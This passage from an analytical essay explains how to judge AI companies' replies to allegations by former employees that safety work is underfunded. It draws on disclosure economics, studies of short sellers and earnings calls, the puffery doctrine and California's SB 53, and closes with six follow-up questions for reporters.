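The timing shows that OpenAI was mostly reacting to its own models. The August pause could not have been an answer to Coxon, who had not yet resigned, or to Robinson, but it is still relevant to what they said. Coxon had left OpenAI by about May, so he had no direct experience of the pauses or the new monitoring. His description of a company "racing straight" to superintelligence needs some qualification after a two-week stop.

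A measure that comes after a complaint is harder to interpret, because the company may have accepted the criticism or may have been working on the change for months. A measure that came before the complaint isn't necessarily sufficient, and tighter controls after each breach would not answer Robinson's objection to trial and error.

### Candour or cheap talk

A concession like Hubinger's can be read generously. He told the public something that Anthropic might not have wanted investors to hear while it was preparing to sell shares for the first time. He gave a number and defended his employer's effort in the same post. People who want companies to be honest about danger should be careful about punishing companies whose staff speak honestly about it.

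On the other reading, a company risks little by making such admissions. If it agrees with the employee who resigned, reporters have no dispute to cover. Some sceptics think warnings about extinction help AI companies by making their products seem all-powerful, though Coxon insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. A company can also say "We do not yet have a plan" more easily when no competitor has one.

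Both readings can be right, because they are about different people. Hubinger may have been sincere while Anthropic's leaders changed nothing. His post didn't commit the company to spending more, and sincerity is hard to judge from outside, so how the company allocates its staff and chips afterwards is a better guide.

A company can also adopt an employee's warning as its own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in September, and OpenAI repeated the phrase in a policy statement that promised to advocate international standards for when development should slow or stop. But most of what OpenAI promised depends on governments and other companies, and it could advocate these standards without moving any researchers to safety teams.

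Anthropic could settle the matter by letting METR report whether the share of its staff and compute going to alignment research rose in the six months after Hubinger's post. Until someone publishes such a figure, a reporter could fairly write that Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan yet for superintelligence, but not that Anthropic has admitted underfunding the search for a plan.

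## Weigh how specific the reply is and what it would cost if false

Few of the replies so far contain a number that a former colleague could contradict, and many readers take the lack of one as a sign of guilt. Whether that inference is justified depends mostly on how companies reply to false allegations.

### A scale of specificity

A reply is specific to the extent that it commits the company to claims someone could check and find false. The table lists the kinds of reply from least to most specific.

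| Level | Example | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | OpenAI's lack of response to Fortune about *The OpenAI Files* | Nothing |
| General praise | "Proud of our track record" | Nothing |
| Denial without figures | OpenAI's statement that it did not cut corners in testing GPT-4o | Proof that staff skipped a required test |
| Figure without a definition | Altman's 20 per cent of computing resources for "safety efforts" | Very little, because OpenAI decides what counts as a safety effort |
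| Defined and dated figure, open to inspection | An invented one: "On 1 March, 43 people spent most of their working time on alignment research, and METR may check the list" | The list |

No reply to a former employee found so far reaches the last level. Anthropic came close on another subject when it gave the dates of the gap in its bioweapon filters and the number of exchanges affected.

Figures matter most when the allegation is about a quantity. When it is about an event, a flat denial can put the company at just as much risk if it is false. OpenAI's statement that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns contains no number, but a single proven case would make it false. A range can also be proven wrong, since "between 40 and 60 people" is false if the true number is 25.

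A company can reply precisely to a claim the former employee didn't make, so it makes sense to check that the reply addresses the original claim before giving the company credit for detail.

### The likelihood ratio

A reply's likelihood ratio is the probability that the company would give that reply if the allegation were true, divided by the probability that it would give it if the allegation were false. A ratio above 1 is a reason to believe the allegation more, and a ratio below 1 is a reason to believe it less. If the ratio is 1, the reply is not evidence either way.

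Nobody has measured these ratios for AI companies, so the figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose companies face 200 allegations, half of them true. They reply vaguely to 85 per cent of the true allegations, specifically deny 5 per cent and concede 10 per cent. They reply vaguely to 65 per cent of the false allegations, specifically deny 35 per cent and concede none.

| Reply | Out of 100 true allegations | Out of 100 false allegations | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the allegation is true, given this reply |
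|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 85 | 65 | 1.3 | 57 per cent |
| Specific denial | 5 | 35 | 0.14 | 12.5 per cent |
| Concession | 10 | 0 | No upper limit | 100 per cent |

Before any reply, an allegation had a 50 per cent chance of being true. Of the 150 allegations that drew a vague reply, 85 were true, or 57 per cent. The change is small because innocent and guilty companies both usually reply vaguely. A specific denial moves the estimate much further, since only five of the 40 allegations that drew one were true, or 12.5 per cent.

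A reader's initial estimate of how likely the allegation is to be true matters more than a vague reply. Such a reply would raise an estimate of 20 per cent to 25 per cent, and one of 80 per cent to 84 per cent. About half a dozen people told Kahn that the Superalignment team was short of compute, which justifies a much higher initial estimate than a single anonymous complaint would.

These figures simplify real replies. They leave out a bare "that is false", which probably falls somewhere between a vague reply and a specific denial. A company might also concede part of a false allegation to end a week of bad press, so a concession isn't quite proof.

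If the company's lawyers insist on a vague reply every time, all 100 true allegations and all 100 false ones get the same answer, so the ratio is 1 and the chance that an allegation is true stays at 50 per cent. If lawyers did this at half of all companies and a reader couldn't tell which half, a vague reply would raise the chance only to about 53 per cent.

OpenAI gave nearly the same statement in June and August 2024, which suggests that something like this happens. The repetition is also a reason not to count a second vague reply from the same press office as new evidence.

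The result depends heavily on the figure of 65. If only five out of 100 falsely accused companies replied vaguely, and the rest gave specific denials, a vague reply would raise the chance that the claim is true to 94 per cent. People who treat a vague reply as damning are in effect assuming that an innocent company would almost always give the facts. Economists have worked out when that assumption is reasonable.

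### Why silence can count against a company

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the basic argument in 1981. Imagine ten AI companies that give their safety teams different shares of their compute, from 1 per cent at the first to 10 per cent at the tenth. Each company knows its share and can prove it at no cost. It can stay silent but can't lie, and it wants readers' estimate of its share to be as high as possible.

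1. If every company stays silent, readers guess the average, 5.5 per cent. The companies with 6 per cent or more would look better if they published, so they do.
2. Readers now know that the silent companies have 5 per cent or less, and guess 3. The companies with 4 and 5 per cent publish.
3. The average for the remaining three is 2 per cent, so the company with 3 publishes.
4. The average for the last two is 1.5 per cent, so the company with 2 publishes.

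Only the company with 1 per cent is left, and readers can work out its share from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, any company that didn't give a figure would have the worst possible one.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure harms the company making it. Suppose that publishing harms each company as much as losing 2 percentage points in readers' estimation, perhaps because rivals learn something from the figure. The companies with 6 per cent or more still publish. Readers guess 3 per cent for the other five. The company with 5 per cent could raise that guess by 2 points if it published, but the harm would be just as large, so it would gain nothing. The companies with 1 to 5 per cent therefore all stay silent, and some of them are better than readers think.

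Ronald Dye added another reason in 1985: a firm may not have the information, and outsiders can't tell whether it does. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the companies at every level have never added up their safety compute. Those companies can't publish, and on average they are no worse than the rest. A company that knows its share is 4 per cent or less can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Readers who understand this would guess about 4.6 per cent for any silent company, below the overall average of 5.5 but far above the worst case.

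Both exceptions apply to safety resources. Chip allocations are commercially sensitive, and a company that answers one allegation with a figure will find it harder to refuse to give one for the next. A company may also not know how many people work on safety if it has never decided whose work counts as safety work.

The exceptions apply less to some facts than to others. A manager knows whether a team of 20 still exists, and disclosing it tells rivals almost nothing. Silence about a fact like that should count for more than silence about the company's total compute.

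Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019) point out in *Non-answers during conference calls* that in Verrecchia's model, a firm also has no reason to pay the cost of disclosure if it isn't selling shares. An AI company that raises money privately can show its figures to a few investors in confidence, so even an innocent company has one more reason to say nothing in public.

### How people read silence in experiments

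Unravelling also requires readers who draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*. One player knew a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing, and the other tried to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

The players who knew the number revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. Many of the guessers were not sceptical enough of silence and guessed too high, unless they had repeated feedback on their earlier guesses. The players who stayed silent expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average.

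News readers are like guessers who get no feedback, because they see a company's vague reply and almost never learn the true headcount. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

But silence in the game had no innocent explanation, because players in that role could reveal the number for free and all knew it. Outside the laboratory, some companies have real secrets, and people who always treated silence as a bad sign would be unfair to them. The experiment supports being somewhat more suspicious of silence than people naturally are, at least when the facts would be easy to reveal.

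### Replies to short sellers

Companies accused by activist short sellers are better studied. These investors bet that a company's share price will fall and then publish a report attacking it, often alleging fraud. Regulators sometimes find out later whether there was any. *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) covers 351 of these reports, published between 1996 and 2018, on companies listed in the United States. It records how each company replied within two weeks and what happened to it afterwards. Some companies replied in more than one way.

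| Reply | Share of reports | Later enforcement by the financial regulator | Later removed from the stock exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 28% | 3% | 26% |
| Additional information | 12% | 2% | 30% |
| Lawsuit, filed or threatened | 6% | 0% | 50% |
| Internal investigation | 4% | 29% | 50% |
| No reply | 69% | 7% | 24% |
| All reports | 100% | 6% | 25% |

Most companies stayed silent. They faced enforcement about twice as often as companies that issued denials, but the 3 per cent rate for denials represents only about three companies. After allowing for other differences between the companies, Brendel and Ryans found no statistically significant link between silence and any outcome they studied.

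Many of the silent companies had little reason to reply. On average, their share prices had not moved when the report came out, while those of the companies that replied had fallen by 14 per cent. Companies replied to 52 per cent of the reports that coincided with the worst share price falls, and to 24 per cent of the others. In most of the study's estimates, they were also 11 to 17 percentage points more likely to reply when the short seller had produced new evidence. Silence after a well-documented and widely read allegation is therefore more unusual than silence after an obscure one, and should raise more suspicion.

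No company in the sample simply admitted that the short seller was right. Brendel and Ryans know of one that did, a Spanish wifi provider called Let's Gowex, but it wasn't in the study because it wasn't listed in the United States.

The study can't show whether specific denials are more trustworthy than vague ones, because Brendel and Ryans did not grade denials by how specific they were. They counted any hostile response as a denial, including an insult. Regulators may still act after a company issues a detailed rebuttal. When the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud in August 2019, its shares fell by 11 per cent in a day. The company rebutted the claims and the price recovered. In December 2020 it agreed to pay $200 million to settle the regulator's charges on issues related to his report.

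Internal investigations were a much worse sign than silence. Of the 14 in the sample, three publicly cleared the company and six found wrongdoing. The other five companies never released the results, and the stock exchange delisted all five. This is probably because directors pay outside lawyers to investigate only when an accusation looks credible. The lawyers' findings are also confidential unless the company releases them. If an AI company announces that a law firm will examine a complaint about safety resources, that is a reason to take the complaint more seriously and to ask in advance whether the company will publish the findings.

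According to a legal note on Mondaq (2025), shareholders argued that a company had conceded the accuracy of a short seller's report by rebutting it generally without addressing each allegation. The Fourth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected the argument because accepting it would set an unworkable standard for companies facing anonymous allegations.

### Unanswered questions on earnings calls

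Executives of listed companies regularly take live questions from financial analysts on calls, so researchers can see what each person asked and how the executive responded. For *Does Silence Speak* (2010), Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen had people read transcripts from 681 companies in 2004. Managers regularly left questions unanswered, and investors treated the silence as bad news. The company's size, performance and risk of being sued were among the best predictors of an unanswered question.

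Gow and colleagues used software to search about two million pairs of questions and answers from 2002 to 2015 for phrases such as "we do not disclose those numbers". They counted about 11 per cent of the responses as non-answers, and the rate was similar from year to year and across industries. The figure is rough because, in a test on 500 responses, the software found only 79 per cent of the real non-answers, and about four in ten of the responses it flagged were answers.

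They found both innocent and guilty reasons for refusing. Managers answered less often when their companies faced more competition, especially if the question was about products, which suggests they were protecting commercial secrets. In a revised version of the paper, Gow and colleagues found that questions about performance tended to draw non-answers, but less so when the news was good, apparently because managers were readier to share good news. Negative, complicated or detailed questions also drew more non-answers.

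Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025), in *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, used two AI models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, to find non-responses in 10,976 earnings-call transcripts from large American companies between 2019 and 2024. Calls with more non-responses had larger forecast errors and more disagreement among analysts. If a refusal were a clear sign of bad news, analysts could lower their forecasts and become more accurate. Liang and Carrasco Kind conclude that managers refuse for too many different reasons for a refusal to be a clear signal. GPT-4 found 23 per cent more conversations containing a non-response than Llama 3.3 did.

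A company that can't answer does better if it explains why. Rice Business' *No News Is Bad News* summarises research on companies that reported their earnings late. Their share prices generally fell, but they fell less when managers explained the delay.

### How far this applies to AI companies

There appears to be no comparable study of AI companies' replies to former employees, and one would be difficult to do. Regulators can eventually establish that a company falsified its accounts, but nobody has the job of establishing whether a safety team had enough chips, so researchers would have no later finding to compare the replies with.

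How much silence should count also depends on the setting. An analyst can ask a follow-up question and ask again three months later, while a reporter often sends one email and prints whatever comes back. An executive on a live call has seconds to respond, so a refusal may just mean they were unprepared, whereas a press office has hours and sometimes weeks. Shareholders can also sue listed companies over what they tell the market, so these companies' specific statements are more reliable than similar ones from a private company.

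Short sellers and former employees also have different motives. A short seller profits if people believe the report, while a former employee may have given up shares by leaving an AI company. These motives affect how likely the allegation was to be true before the company replied, which is separate from what the reply adds.

The variety of reasons for saying nothing does apply to AI companies. Companies in many industries withhold ordinary facts from people who ask politely, so it would be surprising if AI companies with nothing to hide were always forthcoming. The studies support treating a vague reply as weak evidence for an allegation, but they don't support adopting 57 per cent or any other particular figure.

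### What a false statement costs, by venue

A specific denial is strong evidence only if guilty companies seldom make one. They have more reason to avoid it where lying has serious consequences, so the same denial deserves more trust there.

Of the ways a company can reply, an executive's post on X carries the least risk if it is false. The main penalty is embarrassment if a colleague contradicts it. California can also seek penalties for fraudulent business practices, but the California Attorney General lists a maximum of $2,500 per violation, and a court might not see a post about staffing as a business practice.

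A letter to Congress, such as OpenAI's reply to the five senators, is riskier, though less so than it looks. Federal law makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to lie knowingly to the government about something important. But for Congress, the law mainly covers investigations and reviews under the authority of a committee or another congressional office, so it may not cover a reply to senators who write in their own names. A company still has reason to be careful, because the senators could call its executives to testify about the letter.

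Perjury also carries up to five years in prison. The 2026 trial of Musk's case against OpenAI produced some sworn evidence, including Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed releases. That testimony is about the committee's authority, and no sworn figure from the trial for the Superalignment team's compute or staff has turned up. A witness can also mislead a court with a literally true answer and escape conviction, as Samuel Bronston's case showed.

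Companies check their words most carefully when they offer shares to the public. Before doing so in the United States, a company files a description of its business and risks. Investors can sue over an important false or misleading statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors can be personally liable unless they show that they took reasonable care. If an AI company stated in such a filing how many people worked on alignment, the figure would deserve more trust than the same figure in a post.

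A company's other statements can become vaguer when it is preparing to sell shares. American law restricts what the company may say to promote itself during that period, so lawyers tell staff to say little. Gow and colleagues found a related effect among companies that were already listed. These companies were generally more forthcoming before raising money, but less willing to answer questions about future performance, where an answer could bring lawsuits. Anthropic was preparing its first share sale when Coxon resigned in September 2026, so its silence about him has an innocent explanation that would not have existed two years earlier.

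### Puffery

American courts call a company's vague praise of itself "puffery". They reason that no sensible investor would rely on a claim to be excellent or committed, so shareholders usually can't win damages over one, even if it is false. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer that had failed to follow the rules for a government programme. The insurer had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the law and expected to devote significant resources to compliance. A federal appeals court held that these statements were too generic to support the lawsuit.

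OpenAI used very similar language in October 2026, when it said it was investing significant resources in keeping its models monitorable. A court might treat that statement differently in another context, since general words can mislead if the speaker knows specific facts that contradict them. But the doctrine is a useful guide for readers. If judges think a sentence contains nothing an investor could rely on, a reporter shouldn't treat it as an answer to an allegation about headcount.

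The puffery doctrine also helps explain why general praise is so common. A guilty company can use it with little legal risk, and an innocent company's lawyers will recommend it to avoid the risk of a mistake in a detailed reply. Both kinds of company therefore have a reason to be vague, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

### California's rule on false statements

Since January 2026, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025) has applied directly to some of these replies. It covers developers of the most powerful AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning (Wharton, *Developments in Accountable AI*). A developer is "large" if it also has annual revenue of more than $500 million (MultiState, 2025).

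*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bans these developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The section exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

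The word "misleading" could cover a reply that is literally true, which perjury law does not. The rule also isn't limited to formal documents, so a post on X could break it. Suppose a company's framework says that a dedicated team will test whether each model can help with biological weapons. If the company has closed the team and its chief executive posts that the framework is fully in force, California could have a case.

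The rule would still not cover many replies about safety resources. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A false statement about a team that studies bias in chatbots is probably unrelated to such a risk. A false headcount for a team working on cyberattacks might be related, though a company could argue that staffing is too remote from the risk. General praise would probably not break the rule, for much the same reasons that shareholders' lawsuits over it fail.

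The penalty is small for companies of this size. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The embarrassment of losing the case, or the documents that came out in court, might hurt the company more. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under this section, but a former employee who thinks a company has lied can send the Attorney General the evidence.

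A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post, objected that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry, since a company can't break the rule by declining to comment. The law partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require them to publish headcounts or compute shares.

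The rule makes a specific statement about catastrophic risk slightly more credible if it was made in 2026 rather than 2024. It also gives companies another innocent reason to be vague.

### What a false allegation costs

Accusers also take less risk when they are vague. A company can sue a former employee for defamation, but it has to show that the accuser presented something false as fact, as Brendel and Ryans explain in the case of short sellers. Robinson could write that OpenAI's culture was broken with little legal risk because that is an opinion, while someone who invented a list of refused requests for chips could lose a lawsuit.

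A former employee who gives a figure deserves more credit than one who gives only an overall judgment, for the same reason that a company does. Investors seem to weigh claims in a similar way. *Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds* reports that short sellers' campaigns against companies were associated with a fall of about 7 per cent in the share price, and that the effect came from campaigns with specific allegations, not from general claims that the shares were overpriced.

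The threat of a lawsuit will also keep some former employees from sharing accurate figures, because even a company that expects to lose can make them spend a lot on lawyers.

### Six follow-up questions

A vague first reply is weak evidence because innocent and guilty companies both send one. A follow-up question can help tell them apart. Continuing the earlier example, again with invented figures, suppose a reporter follows up with the 150 companies that replied vaguely. Of the 65 that faced false allegations, 40 now give a specific denial, compared with only five of the 85 that faced true ones. Of the 105 companies that are still vague, 80 face true allegations, so the chance that an allegation against a vague company is true rises from 57 to 76 per cent.

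The questions work best if they are short, because even innocent companies refuse to answer detailed ones more often. It also helps to give companies a few days to answer and to print the question beside the answer.

1. **Which sentence of the allegation is false?** A company can answer this without revealing any secrets. If it can't or won't name one, a reporter can write that it disputed no particular claim when asked.
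2. **What is the correct figure, on what date, and what does it count?** This turns "we have a large safety team" into something a former colleague could contradict. If the company counts everyone who works on refusals and spam filters, readers can see that and judge the figure accordingly.
3. **What was the figure a year earlier, counted in the same way?** Most allegations are about a decline, and a single number can't show one. A company that is expanding its safety work should be glad to answer.
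4. **Does anyone at the company keep this figure?** If the answer is no, the company's silence is less suspicious, as in Dye's model. But the company then has little basis for saying that its safety resources are adequate.
5. **If the figure has to stay secret, what harm would it do to publish a range or last year's number?** A company with a real secret can usually describe the harm in general terms. If it refuses a rough, outdated figure as well, commercial secrecy becomes a less convincing explanation.
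6. **Will a named executive sign the answer, or will the company let an outside reviewer check it and publish the result?** Both would make a false answer more costly. A company that gives a confident figure to a reporter but refuses both may still be telling the truth, though its figure deserves less weight than one it was willing to have checked.
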